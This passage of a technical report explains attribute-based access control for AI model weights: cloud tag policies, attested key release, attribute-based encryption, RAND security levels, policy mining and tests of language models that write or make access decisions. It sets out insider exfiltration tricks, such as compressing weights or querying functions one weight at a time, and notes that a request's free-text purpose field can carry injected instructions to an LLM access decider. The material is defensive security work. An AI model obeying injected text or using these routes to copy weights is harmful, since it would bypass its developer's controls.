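| Azure | Custom security attributes | Tags on a file | Yes, as text, including several values |
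| Databricks (models) | The groups named in the policy | Tags on a model, or on the schema or catalog above it | No |

### Running a model and downloading it

Databricks' *Unity Catalog privileges reference* states that the EXECUTE privilege on a registered model lets a user download the model's files as well as run it, although the name suggests only permission to run it. A policy that gives 200 staff EXECUTE on a level 3 checkpoint therefore lets all 200 download the weights, even if most of them only want to query the model.

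Separating the two requires something between the user and the model. On Databricks this can be a "model service", which receives queries and passes them to a model. The service uses its owner's permissions, so the people who query it don't need access to the model itself, according to Databricks' *Discover and govern access to model services*. The model can be one that Databricks hosts or one from an outside provider. An AI developer needs the same separation for its own checkpoints, with EXECUTE granted only to the program that serves the model and everyone else given a separate permission to query that program.

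The service then needs its own label. The PDP checks the owner's access to the model, so the model's level 3 tag doesn't stop a colleague with clearance 1 from querying it through the service. Databricks requires separate grant policies for models and model services, which at least makes the developer decide on both. Changes to these permissions can take a few minutes to reach the service, which lengthens the exposure window when someone loses access.

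AWS treats reading a file from S3 and querying a hosted model as different actions, so a policy can allow one without the other. Writing such a policy requires care on any platform, because a permission's name may not make clear whether it includes access to the file.

### Who may write the tags

When access depends on tags, changing a tag on a person or on data can change who has access, even if the policies stay the same. Permission to set a tag can therefore amount to permission to grant access. A developer may tightly restrict who can edit its policies and still let dozens of engineers edit tags, because tags began as a tool for organising resources and splitting bills.

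The most direct defence is to restrict changes to the tags that matter. On AWS, this statement reserves the "level" and "project" tags on buckets for a labelling service:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:TagResource", "s3:UntagResource"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ForAnyValue:StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "aws:TagKeys": ["level", "project"] },
    "StringNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/duty": "labelling" }
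  }
}
```

Other staff can still edit tags such as "owner". The rule ignores capitalization because some AWS services let a resource have both a "Level" and a "level" tag, and AWS warns that a condition would then match only one of them. The "duty" tag needs the same protection because it determines who can apply labels. The permission to switch off tag-based control for a bucket needs it too.

If people outside the labelling service may change a tag, the rule should test both the tag's current value and the value the request would set. deGraaf explains that checking only one lets people make unintended changes. With both tests, a policy can also let a project lead raise a level but not lower it. For four levels, this takes six pairs of current and new values: 1 to 2, 3 or 4; 2 to 3 or 4; and 3 to 4.

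Object tags need a stricter rule, because S3 replaces an object's whole set of tags with each update. Someone who updates the owner tag without resending the level tag erases the level. Only the labelling service should have permission to write object tags.

A developer can also block the creation of anything without a label. AWS now accepts tags in the request that creates a bucket, and an organisation-wide rule can require them. One common rule checks that every tag name in the request is on an approved list. A request with no tags passes that check, so AWS's example for another service also checks that the request contains at least one tag. A rule that requires a specific tag and value, such as project = atlas, rejects untagged requests. On Databricks, new models inherit tags from their catalog or schema. Setting level = 4 there gives new models a strict default, which the labelling service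 can then lower for individual models.

The people who apply tags should not be the ones who benefit from them. Databricks requires permission on both the model and the tag to apply a "governed tag", the kind its access policies use. A researcher with "all privileges" on a model may still lack permission on the tag, so a model's owner doesn't necessarily get to choose its sensitivity level. Google Cloud similarly requires permission on both the tag value and the resource. In Azure, even the directory's most senior administrators can't read or assign custom security attributes by default, though they can give themselves the role that allows it.

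*ABAC row filtering and column masking policies, governed tags, and data classification*, by Ispas, Wilder and colleagues, describes how Databricks expects customers to divide the work. A governance team defines the tags, administrators write the policies, data stewards apply tags where the automatic classifier hasn't, and everyone else produces or uses data. The platform doesn't enforce this division by itself. Anyone who owns a schema can write a grant policy for it, so researchers shouldn't own the schemas that hold restricted models.

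Governed tags have a fixed list of names and can have a fixed list of values, which keeps teams from writing the same sensitivity level in different ways. They have been generally available since 2 April 2026, according to Databricks' *April 2026* (2026). Workspace administrators can create new governed tags by default, so a developer that wants one vocabulary should remove that permission.

### Gaps in service support

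A tag rule works only where the cloud service reads tags. The 2020 review found that about 43% of AWS's permissions for creating resources let a customer both tag a new resource and restrict which tags it could have. By February 2024, the share had risen to about 58%, according to the ramimac.me update. But the total number of these permissions had almost doubled, so the number without full tag support had probably grown too, by roughly 40%.

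AWS services also use different commands to add tags, including TagResource, AddTags, CreateTags and AddTagsToResource, so a rule that protects the "level" tag everywhere has to list the commands service by service. The review called tag-based control on AWS useful but hard to recommend without reservations.

For anyone storing weights, tag-based access control has improved most in S3. The 2024 update listed bucket creation as one of two prominent actions that still couldn't require tags. AWS has since fixed that and added access rules based on bucket tags. Buckets now use the same condition keys as most other services, while objects still have their own.

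A training job on AWS runs under a role, so anyone who can pass a role to a job can use that job to read whatever the role can read. AWS warns that tags don't reliably control who may pass a role to a service, so a developer should list the permitted roles by name. The developer should also check AWS's table of tag support for every service that handles weights, including the one that holds the encryption keys.

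For new systems, deGraaf thought that putting each application in a separate cloud account was usually safer and easier than separating applications with tags. The same reasoning applies to level 4 weights. If the weights have their own account, a wrong tag can expose them only to people and programs that already have some access to that account. Tags are better suited to separating the many projects and datasets at levels 2 and 3, where separate accounts would be too cumbersome and a mistake would do less harm.

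## Enforcing the decision where weights are stored, decrypted and loaded

A correct tag on a storage bucket keeps unauthorized users from reading the checkpoints inside it, but doesn't protect a copy that a training job saved to a server's local disk. An access decision takes effect only where a policy enforcement point (PEP) can refuse the request. A checkpoint passes through several places between storage and the chip that runs it, and some of them may have no PEP.

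### From the bucket to the accelerator

Suppose a researcher starts a job that tests a level 3 Atlas checkpoint on a server with eight accelerators. The storage service sends the encrypted file to the server, a key service supplies the key, and the accelerators hold the decrypted weights in memory until the job ends. A different component controls access at each stage:

| Stage | PEP | Attributes it can see | Copies that escape it |
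|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Storage service | The person or job, the file's tags, the network address | Backups and replicas with their own permissions; files already downloaded |
| Decryption | Key service | The person, the job, the label, the server's attestation | Unencrypted files; keys already released |
| Server memory and local disk | Operating system | Usually just an account name and file permissions | Caches, temporary files, and crash dumps sent elsewhere |
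| Accelerator memory | Accelerator firmware | The signature on the code, the chip's configuration | Anything that approved code outputs |
| Queries to the running model | The service that receives them | The person or agent, the text and number of queries | Saved answers |

The operating system is usually the weakest enforcement point. If Atlas and Borealis jobs run under the same account, a Borealis job can read an Atlas checkpoint that an earlier job left in the server's cache. Running each job under its own account prevents this, as does keeping only encrypted files on the local disk.

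Backups are easy to overlook. The backup program needs permission to read every bucket, so anyone who can restore its files to a location they choose can get any checkpoint, whatever its tags. If the backup holds only encrypted weights and the keys are stored elsewhere, that person gets a file they can't use.

RAND's SL2 measures allow untracked copies inside the company's network if every copy meets the same security requirements. The developer must either block noncompliant copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, weights stay in a few centrally managed locations and researchers can't make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve setting up full copies, for a new data centre for example, and their approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance. Disks outlast the jobs that use them, so RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends tracking and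 destroying retired hardware.

### Releasing a key

Encryption lets a developer control access even to copies it has lost track of, because every encrypted copy needs the same key. The key service becomes the policy enforcement point (PEP). At SL2, RAND asks for 256-bit encryption, keys held in a key management system, and authentication before anyone can use the keys.

Each checkpoint has its own file key, which is only 32 bytes long. The key service encrypts, or "wraps", the file key with a master key that never leaves the service. Releasing it for the researcher's job might go like this:

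1. The server downloads the encrypted checkpoint, its wrapped file key and its signed label.
2. The server asks the key service for the file key, naming the researcher and the job.
3. The key service replies with a fresh random number.
4. The accelerator creates a temporary public key and a matching secret key in its protected memory. It signs the random number, the public key and the measurements of its firmware.
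5. A verifier checks this evidence and reports accelerator.firmware = approved to the policy decision point (PDP).
6. The PDP evaluates the rule, using the attributes of the researcher and the job, the label and the verifier's report.
7. If the decision is Permit, the key service unwraps the file key, encrypts it with the accelerator's public key and sends it.
8. The accelerator recovers the file key and decrypts the weights in its own memory.

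The rule in step 6 could be:

```
release key if  action = load
           and  resource.project is one of subject.projects
           and  subject.clearance >= resource.level
           and  job.code = signed
           and  accelerator.firmware = approved
           and  age(attestation) <= 5 minutes
```

The accelerator has to sign its public key along with the other evidence. Otherwise an attacker who controls the server could forward its genuine evidence with their own public key and receive a file key they can read. The wrapped key also needs a tamper-proof link to its label. Without one, someone could attach the label of a released model to the wrapped key of a level 3 checkpoint, and the PDP would evaluate the wrong label.

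The server's main processor should never handle the decrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to cut off the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and to re-encrypt the data before restoring access. Accelerators must also encrypt what they send each other, since a large model's weights and intermediate results travel over cables between chips.

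A key service can't take back a key it has released, so if the researcher leaves Atlas at noon, a job that loaded the checkpoint at 11:00 keeps running. The developer could require jobs to renew their permission every hour and have approved code erase the key and the weights if renewal fails. This works only if the code on the accelerator is trustworthy, so the rule checks that code's signature.

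RAND's SL4 measures are stricter. The key must originate inside the protected environment that runs the model and exist nowhere else. That environment may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. Taken literally, the key requirement rules out a central service that sends file keys to many servers. A developer with thousands of accelerators would probably have to treat a group of them, together with a key service in protected hardware, as one environment.

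At SL5, RAND also bars any system for recovering lost keys, because an attacker could use it too. The developer then needs another copy of the weights protected by a different key, or a hardware failure could destroy a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

### Attribute-based encryption

With a key service, the developer has to keep the PDP running and trust it to apply the rule. Attribute-based encryption builds the rule into the encryption, so a person's key works only if their attributes satisfy the rule. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters proposed the idea in 2004, and it has two main forms.

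In ciphertext-policy encryption, the encrypted file carries the policy and each person's secret key carries attributes. An Atlas checkpoint might have this policy:

```
(project-atlas AND clearance-3) OR weight-custodian
```

An Atlas researcher with clearance 3 can decrypt it, and so can a custodian from any project. A researcher with clearance 4 also needs "clearance-3" in their key, because the policy checks for that exact attribute.

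Key-policy encryption puts the attributes on the file and the policy in the person's key. The checkpoint would be labeled "level-3" and "project-atlas", and a researcher's key might open files that match "project-atlas AND (level-1 OR level-2 OR level-3)". This suits sensitivity labels because whoever encrypts the file only has to label it. The ciphertext-policy form suits an owner who wants to choose who can read each file.

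The encryption scheme must prevent people from combining their keys to gain access that none of them has alone. If a checkpoint requires both "project-atlas" and "clearance-3", a person with only the first attribute and a person with only the second should not be able to open it together.

A simplified version with small numbers shows how this works. Let the secret that unlocks the file be 10. For the AND, the encryption splits it into two shares, 4 for "project-atlas" and 6 for "clearance-3". (For an OR, each side would get the whole 10.) Each person's key also contains a random number that multiplies every share it recovers. Someone with both attributes and the random number 3 gets:

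3 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 30 = 3 × 10

Another part of that person's key cancels the 3 and leaves 10. Now suppose that the first person's random number is 3 and the second's is 5. Together they get:

3 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 42

That is neither 3 × 10 nor 5 × 10, so neither person's key can turn it into the secret. Real schemes do this with very large numbers hidden in exponents, so nobody can read the shares or remove the random numbers.

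Larger policies require more computation. In an influential 2007 ciphertext-policy scheme by John Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, encryption takes two exponentiations for each attribute in the policy, plus two more. Decryption takes up to two pairings, a slower operation on elliptic curves, for each attribute it uses, plus one. If every operation took 5 milliseconds, encrypting under the three-attribute policy above would take 40 milliseconds, and an Atlas researcher could decrypt in 25 milliseconds.

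That overhead is small for a 32-byte file key, but it would be prohibitive if the scheme had to process terabytes of weights in small blocks. The sensible design encrypts the weights once with a fast ordinary cipher and applies attribute-based encryption only to the file key. This also makes policy changes fast. A run with 1,440 checkpoints of 140 GB each holds about 200 TB, which would take more than two days to re-encrypt at one gigabyte per second, while encrypting the 1,440 file keys under a new policy would take about a minute.

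Revocation is the main weakness. If a researcher leaves Atlas, the developer can't cancel "project-atlas", because everyone else on the project depends on it, and the researcher's key still works on any file they can reach. One remedy is to add a date to both the policy and the keys, and to issue new keys every day to everyone who still qualifies. The researcher then keeps access until the day ends. The developer also has to rewrap the stored files' keys every day, because yesterday's key still opens a file key wrapped yesterday. If the researcher has already extracted the file key, the developer has to re-encrypt the weights under a new one so that the old key can't decrypt future copies.

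Attribute-based encryption also can't check a laptop's current state, count downloads or require a second approval, since decryption needn't involve a server. Whoever issues the keys could make one that decrypts every file encrypted under the scheme. For weights in daily use, a key service gives better control and keeps a log. Attribute-based encryption makes more sense for files that must leave the reach of the developer's policy decision point (PDP), such as a restricted dataset sent to several partners.

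### After the permit

Suppose the researcher plans to sell the Atlas checkpoint. The researcher's clearance is valid, the project matches, the laptop is healthy, and a manager has approved the work ticket. The PDP correctly returns Permit, because no attribute records what the researcher intends to do with the file. Attribute-based access control can refuse the researcher's next request, but it can't prevent them from copying, converting or sending the decrypted weights they already have.

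Requiring a second approver helps only if the approver notices something wrong or refuses to take part. Better vetting makes a dishonest insider less likely, but one who gets through still satisfies every access rule. A developer therefore has to limit what even an authorised reader can do.

RAND's answer at SL3 is that nobody should have direct read access to the weights, including authorised staff. They work through one of several restricted interfaces instead:

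| Interface | What limits copying | Most people who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions, such as text in and text out | The security team certifies that the function is hard to misuse | RAND gives no number |
| Any code, with limited output | A cap on the total data that leaves | 100 |
| Any code, on an isolated network | No outside connections, and no devices carried in or out | 50 |

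RAND allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights. An attribute-based system can treat each interface as a separate action with its own rule. According to RAND, many existing workflows meet none of these conditions because popular tools for debugging and interpretability research give full access to the weights.

Functions are hard to review because they can leak the weights without copying the file. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a program can call it once for every weight in the model. An engineer could also extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any loss function they supply and returns the result.

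An output cap doesn't depend on anyone recognising such tricks. RAND suggests limiting total output per year to less than 1% of the size of the weights. Its example of 400 KB an hour comes to about 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model. It also suggests that perhaps 50 researcher accounts could each have a monthly quota of 1 GB. Together, those quotas would allow 600 GB of output a year, so they're safe only if a much lower cap applies to the total.

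The cap also has to allow for compression. A thief can store each weight in 4 bits and still have a model that works well, and part of a model may be enough. RAND advises assuming that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 GB, which the 50 accounts could send out in two months.

### Enclaves, signed code and a physical cap

At SL4, RAND moves the cap into hardware and applies it to every network connection that leaves the protected setup. It suggests a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year, but says that setting the right figure needs more research. For a 1 TB model, this allows about 1.6 KB per second, or roughly 400 tokens of text per second for all users combined. That is enough for a research team but not for a public service with millions of users.

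Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides have a point, because the effect depends on how large the weights are relative to the output people need. Even at 1.6 KB per second, someone could steal a 500 MB adapter in less than four days and a secret training recipe in seconds.

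The SL5 draft avoids much of the problem by covering internal work rather than public services. Training, inference and interpretability research on covered models take place inside isolated Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no network connection to any other. Hardware limits the outbound data rate so that stealing the weights would take an attacker unacceptably long, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

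The draft leaves the rate to each developer and warns that the method fails if the outputs people need approach the size of the weights. To save bandwidth, a developer could remove a model's written reasoning from its answers, or combine experimental results inside the enclave and send out only a summary. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media, such as drives that staff carry between buildings. This requirement could rule out training one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

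The draft allows only tested and signed code to run inside an enclave, including the small programs that carry out individual operations on an accelerator. It also bans interactive coding there, so a researcher can't open a session and type a command to read the weights. Staff and AI models can still experiment with unreviewed code elsewhere on the protected network, where the covered weights aren't present.

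These measures make it much harder for an insider to steal the weights, but they leave some people with a great deal of power. Anyone who can sign code for the enclave can, in effect, give a program access to the weights, so signing needs its own attributes and a second approver. Staff who handle the encrypted drives could take one, though it would be useless without the key. The draft suggests splitting keys between people so that nobody can use a key alone, but two of them could still collude.

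### What developers publish, and what the EU asks

In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it had adopted for more capable models, Anthropic said that any employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. The report also described "preliminary" limits on outbound data from the systems that hold weights, which Anthropic expected to tighten until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult.

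The same report lists role-based access and "context-aware access controls". Context-aware controls often check attributes such as the device or location, but Anthropic doesn't say what it checks or whether these controls apply to weights. The closest match to sensitivity labels is in Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which called for "multiple clearance levels, data classification, and granular, per-role permission sets". Anthropic (2026) still shows these plans on its policy page, but it described them as non-binding.

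The ASL-3 standard doesn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Its threat model therefore leaves out the people best placed to pass the two-person check and then misuse the weights. Before a revision in May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

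Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For AI that can automate research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself, the policy recommends that developers restrict even the insiders with the most access, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

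*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and that Anthropic probably can't withstand corporate spies at those companies. This is an outsider's inference, not evidence of a theft, but it identifies a real gap in access rules. A cloud provider's engineer who controls the server may bypass the developer's PDP. Releasing keys only to attested accelerators would narrow that gap, as long as the chips resist someone with physical access.

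OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to research weights stored on its infrastructure needed approval from more than one person, and that permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, based on RAND's, for models that reach particular capabilities, but doesn't explain how the company decides individual requests. None of the three companies says in these documents whether it uses attribute-based access control for weights, though an attribute-based system could enforce a rule that tests a person's role, a justification and a second approval.

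Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security measures apply to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Signatories agree to keep a register of the devices and locations that store unreleased weights, to control and monitor access to them, and to encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use. The code also calls for confidential computing where feasible, security reviews of the software that can reach weights, and background checks on people who could gain access. It doesn't prescribe how to decide who gets access, so a signatory could use access lists, roles or attributes.

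## Writing, testing and auditing the rules

An auditor at an AI developer may ask who can read the Atlas checkpoint today. If the developer uses an access list, the auditor can look up the answer there, but under attribute-based access control, someone has to evaluate the rules for every subject in every relevant circumstance.

### Who can read this file?

Suppose the developer has 2,000 subjects and requests can arrive in 12 circumstances, one for each combination of four device tiers and three networks. Answering the auditor's question for one checkpoint then takes 2,000 × 12 = 24,000 evaluations, or 24 seconds at a millisecond each. Repeating this for all 1,440 checkpoints of a training run would take 9.6 hours.

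If the rules test only a file's label, checkpoints with the same label have the same readers, so an auditor can check each label instead of each checkpoint. Twenty projects and four sensitivity levels make 80 labels, which take 32 minutes to check. This method fails if any rule refers to a particular file.

AI agents add little work to an audit, because an agent can read a file only if the rules permit both the agent and the person it acts for. The auditor can therefore evaluate each subject separately and combine the results. If 50 of the 2,000 subjects are agents that could act for any of the other 1,950, the auditor evaluates 2,000 subjects instead of 97,500 pairs of person and agent.

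The answer comes with conditions, such as "researcher-417, from a top-tier laptop on the office network". It therefore helps to list the subjects who could read the file in at least one circumstance, and separately those who could read it right now. The first list matters more for weights, because a dishonest researcher can go to the office to meet the conditions. The second list can change without any administrative action, and NIST's *Comparison of ABAC Standards for Data Services* gives the example of a threat level that moves from low to high. An auditor should record the time and the attribute values behind each answer.

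Neither list includes people who can't read the file but could give themselves access by editing a tag or a staff record, so the auditor has to ask about them separately.

### Deriving rules from existing permissions

A developer that moves from access lists to attributes starts with thousands of permissions and no rules. Policy mining automatically derives rules from those permissions. *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (Xu and Stoller, 2013) introduced the first policy mining algorithm for ABAC. It takes a set of permissions, each made up of a user, a resource and an operation, plus the attributes of the users and resources. It should produce a set of rules that grants exactly those permissions, names individual users or files only when necessary, and is as short as possible.

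Without the last two requirements, the problem would be trivial. The algorithm could write one rule per permission, such as "researcher-417 may read atlas-90000", and the result would be as hard to manage as the old lists. With them, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Xu and Stoller's algorithm therefore takes shortcuts:

1. It picks a permission that no rule covers yet, such as researcher-417 reading atlas-90000.
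2. It writes a narrow rule from the attributes involved: people on Atlas may read this Atlas checkpoint.
3. It tries to replace specific values with a relationship, such as "the person's projects include the file's project". It keeps the broader rule only if that rule grants nothing outside the existing permissions.
4. It merges similar rules and drops conditions that make no difference.
5. It selects the rules that cover the most permissions for their length, until every permission is covered.

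They wrote small policies for a university, a hospital and a project-management system, generated permissions from them, and checked whether the algorithm could recover the rules. The mined rules differed only slightly from the originals, and matched them exactly when the algorithm had to keep the condition on resource type.

A developer who uses an algorithm that looks for short rules should mark clearance, level and device state as conditions it must keep, because a condition that makes no difference today may matter later. If everyone on the Atlas project currently has clearance 3 or above, the algorithm will drop the clearance test from the rule for level 3 checkpoints. An intern with clearance 1 who later joins the project can then read those checkpoints.

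The 2013 algorithm also can't produce the comparison "clearance at least level", because its rule language has no inequalities. It would have to list the permitted values, much as a developer does on AWS.

### When old mistakes become policy

A policy that exactly fits the old permissions reproduces every mistake in them. Xu and Stoller note that excess access often comes from people who change jobs and keep their old permissions. If a researcher moved to Borealis last year but is still on the Atlas access lists, an exact policy needs a special rule to preserve that access, which would make the oversight look deliberate.

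Leftover access usually doesn't match the person's current attributes, so a rule that grants it is long and covers few permissions. An extended version of the algorithm reports permissions that only low-quality rules like these cover, and leaves them out of the policy. The user sets the threshold, perhaps by guessing that 3% of permissions are wrong, and then reviews the reported permissions.

This works for isolated mistakes. If a whole team of 12 moved from Atlas to Borealis and everyone kept their access, the algorithm could find a short rule that lets that team read Atlas checkpoints, and none of that access would look suspicious. Project leads should therefore review the rules as well as the list of suspects.

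Where no reliable access lists exist, a developer can mine the log of past requests. Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, point out that a log shows only a lower bound on permissions, because people don't use everything they are allowed to use. The rules must be able to grant some access that the log doesn't contain. Their score for a policy, where lower is better, is:

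score = size of rules + w₁ × (unlogged permissions granted ÷ number of users) + w₂ × (share of logged requests refused)

The user chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose 70 of 200 staff work on Atlas, and the log shows 50 of them reading each of 100 checkpoints. A rule that admits everyone on Atlas has a size of 3, one each for the person's project, the file's project and the action. It grants 20 × 100 = 2,000 unlogged permissions, so its score is 3 + 10w₁. A rule that names the 50 readers has a size of 52 and grants nothing extra, so the project rule has the better score only if w₁ is below 4.9.

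The log can't show whether the other 20 people should have access. It may also omit permissions that staff need only in an emergency, and it includes any downloads by a thief with a stolen password. For model weights, a high w₁ and a manual list of emergency permissions would be the cautious choice.

### Test data for policies

Researchers have very little real data on which to test these methods, because organisations don't publish their access policies. Bui, Mauvais and colleagues (2025), in *ABAC Lab*, collected five datasets in a common format:

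| Dataset | Users | Resources | Rules | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 21 | 16 | 6 | 43 |
| Project management | 19 | 40 | 5 | 101 |
| University | 22 | 34 | 10 | 168 |
| Workforce management | 353 | 250 | 28 | 15,858 |
| Electronic documents | 500 | 300 | 25 | 32,961 |

The first three come from Xu and Stoller. The two larger ones are based on case studies of software sold by real companies, though a program generated the users and files. Bui and colleagues left out time conditions and obligations, so the collection helps little with rules that depend on changing circumstances. None of the datasets covers model weights.

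The accompanying software can generate logs with deliberate errors, show which permissions each rule grants, and evaluate a file of requests in one batch. For auditors, it can also list the users who can access a given resource.

### Language models that write rules

*Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) tests Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT on the mining problem. More and Sural generated random users and files, wrote rules to decide which users could access which files, and asked the models to recover the rules from the decisions. They compared the models' rules with the originals but not with the output of an ordinary mining algorithm.

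On small tests with 225 decisions, Gemini Pro was nearly perfect. ChatGPT did poorly on three of the five tests, so the larger tests used only the two Gemini models. These tests had 500 to 5,000 decisions, about 10% of them permits. The table shows some of the results when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns are estimates from the published rates, assuming exactly 10% permits.

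| Model and number of decisions | Accuracy | Share of grants that were correct | Share of valid permissions found | Wrongful grants | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Flash, 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 3 | 72 |
| Pro, 4,000 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 1,140 | 60 |
| Flash, 5,000 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 48 | 425 |
| Pro, 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 49 | 220 |

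A policy that refused everyone would have an accuracy of 0.90 on these tests, slightly better than Flash's score on 5,000 decisions. At 4,000 decisions, most of the access that Pro's rules granted should have been refused. Flash made very few wrongful grants on the same test, but it wrote 112 rules to replace the original 20. The results are also somewhat inflated, because More and Sural reran a prompt when accuracy or the share of correct grants fell below 0.9, and kept the better attempt.

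Newer models may do much better, but a developer doesn't have to trust any model with this task. An ordinary program can compare each proposed rule with the existing permissions and reject any that grants too much. More and Sural instead put that restriction in the prompt. Pro followed it almost perfectly on the small tests, while Flash got worse as the share of permits rose.

### Language models that make the decision

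Zisad and Hasan (2026), in *LLMAC*, replaced the rules with a language model that decides each request and explains its decision. They tested it on a class-management program with seven policies, such as "a homework needs at least two reviews before anyone can grade it". They generated 10,000 synthetic requests and used 10% of them to fine-tune Mistral 7B, a small open model. The fine-tuned model reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for attribute-based rules, 27.5% for control by file owners and 14.5% for role-based rules.

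The baselines were weak. The attribute-based one got every grading request wrong, even though attribute rules can easily test a condition like "review_count >= 2". The program that generated the requests computed the right answers from the written policies, so rules given the same information would have scored 100%.

Zisad and Hasan don't report how many errors were wrongful grants and how many were wrongful refusals. The published rates are consistent with a test of 200 requests in which the only errors were three refusals of valid requests to replace homework. If so, only 29 requests should have been permitted, and 26 of those were uploads, which the policy allows anyone to make. A one-line rule that permits uploads and refuses everything else would then also score 98.5%.

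An attacker can also manipulate a model that makes access decisions. If the request includes a free-text purpose, the attacker can write instructions to the model there. Zisad and Hasan leave such attacks to future work.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide for weights

Accuracy counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant equally. A wrongful refusal may delay an engineer by an hour, but a wrongful grant may put a copy of the weights permanently outside the company's control. A system that is 98.5% accurate makes 150 errors in 10,000 requests. If one in 100 of those errors were a wrongful grant, a developer with 10,000 requests a day would wrongly grant about 550 a year.

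A small test can't rule out such a rate. If the reconstruction of Zisad and Hasan's results is right, the model refused all 171 requests that it should have refused. Even if those requests were a fair sample of future ones, this would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of wrongful grants is below about 1.7%. An attacker's requests aren't a fair sample, because an attacker who finds one that the system wrongly permits can send it again. One faulty rule may therefore be enough to lose every checkpoint it covers.

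In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) measured how often a conventional machine-learning classifier and a set of mined rules wrongly granted or refused access. They used the electronic-documents policy from ABAC Lab and deliberately reversed 15% of the training labels. On the requests that their best rule set could answer, the classifier granted 24% of those it should have refused, and the rules granted 12.5%. The rates of wrongful refusal were 4.4% for the classifier and 1.1% for the rules. These error rates would make either method unacceptable for controlling access to model weights.

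They also show that reporting only one kind of error can mislead. One selection method produced a set of rules that refused every request, so it never granted access wrongly, but nobody could have worked under it.

### Prohibitions written from a description

A small, trusted program placed after a learned system can limit the damage from that system by blocking certain requests regardless of the model's output. A person usually writes the program's list of prohibitions after reading a description of the policy. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested how often such lists are wrong. One of the researchers and three Claude models wrote prohibitions from the prose descriptions of ABAC Lab's five policies. The models had no access to the formal rules.

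Only the two larger policies contained explicit restrictions, such as "only members of the sales department can view invoices". Many of the prohibitions based on these sentences blocked requests that the full policy permits:

| Writer | Prohibitions that blocked a permitted request |
|---|---|
| One of the researchers | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 (58%) |
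| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 (66%) |

Most of these prohibitions matched the sentence they came from but conflicted with another rule. The sentence about invoices, for example, conflicts with a later rule that lets auditors read them. Such conflicts accounted for 97% of the permitted requests that the prohibitions blocked. Without a check, the lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the requests that the two policies permit.

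At an AI developer, the rule "only Atlas researchers may read Atlas checkpoints" could easily have the same fault. If it were an absolute prohibition, it would also block the backup service, the weight custodians and the program that serves the model.

Twelve of the 113 prohibitions that the Claude models wrote had the opposite fault and blocked nothing. One restricted registered private recipients, but the dataset had only unregistered ones. For weights, this fault is more dangerous. If a rule bars subjects with type = contractor from level 4 but the staff directory lists them as "external", the rule never applies, though everyone may believe it does.

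Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati recommend checking each prohibition against every possible request and confirming that it blocks at least one request but none that the policy permits. Random testing isn't enough, because if a prohibition wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a sample of 1,000 has about an even chance of missing the fault. The complete check took a fraction of a second on a 2014 laptop.

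The method treats the existing policy as correct, so it rejects any prohibition that conflicts with a permission. At a developer where outdated permissions have built up over years, the permission may be the one that is wrong, so someone should review each conflict before deciding which rule to change.

### Testing a change before release

Misconfigured policies compromise systems more often than broken cryptography does, according to Hu, Kuhn and Yaga (2017), in *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models*, a NIST guide also known as SP 800-192. The guide explains how the effect of a mistake depends on the type of rule:

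| Mistake | In a permit rule | In a deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| A condition is missing, so the rule covers too much | Wrongful grants | Wrongful refusals |
| There is an extra condition, so the rule covers too little | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants |

Reviewers tend to look hardest at changes that remove a condition, but the table shows why they should look just as hard at changes that add a condition to a deny rule.

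The simplest tests are unit cases, which are single requests with known answers. For level 3 Atlas checkpoints, they might include:

| Request | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Cleared Atlas researcher, compliant laptop | Permit |
| The same researcher, laptop with no recorded status | Refuse |
| Atlas researcher with clearance 2 | Refuse |
| Borealis researcher with clearance 4 | Refuse |
| Cleared Atlas researcher, checkpoint with no recorded category | Refuse |

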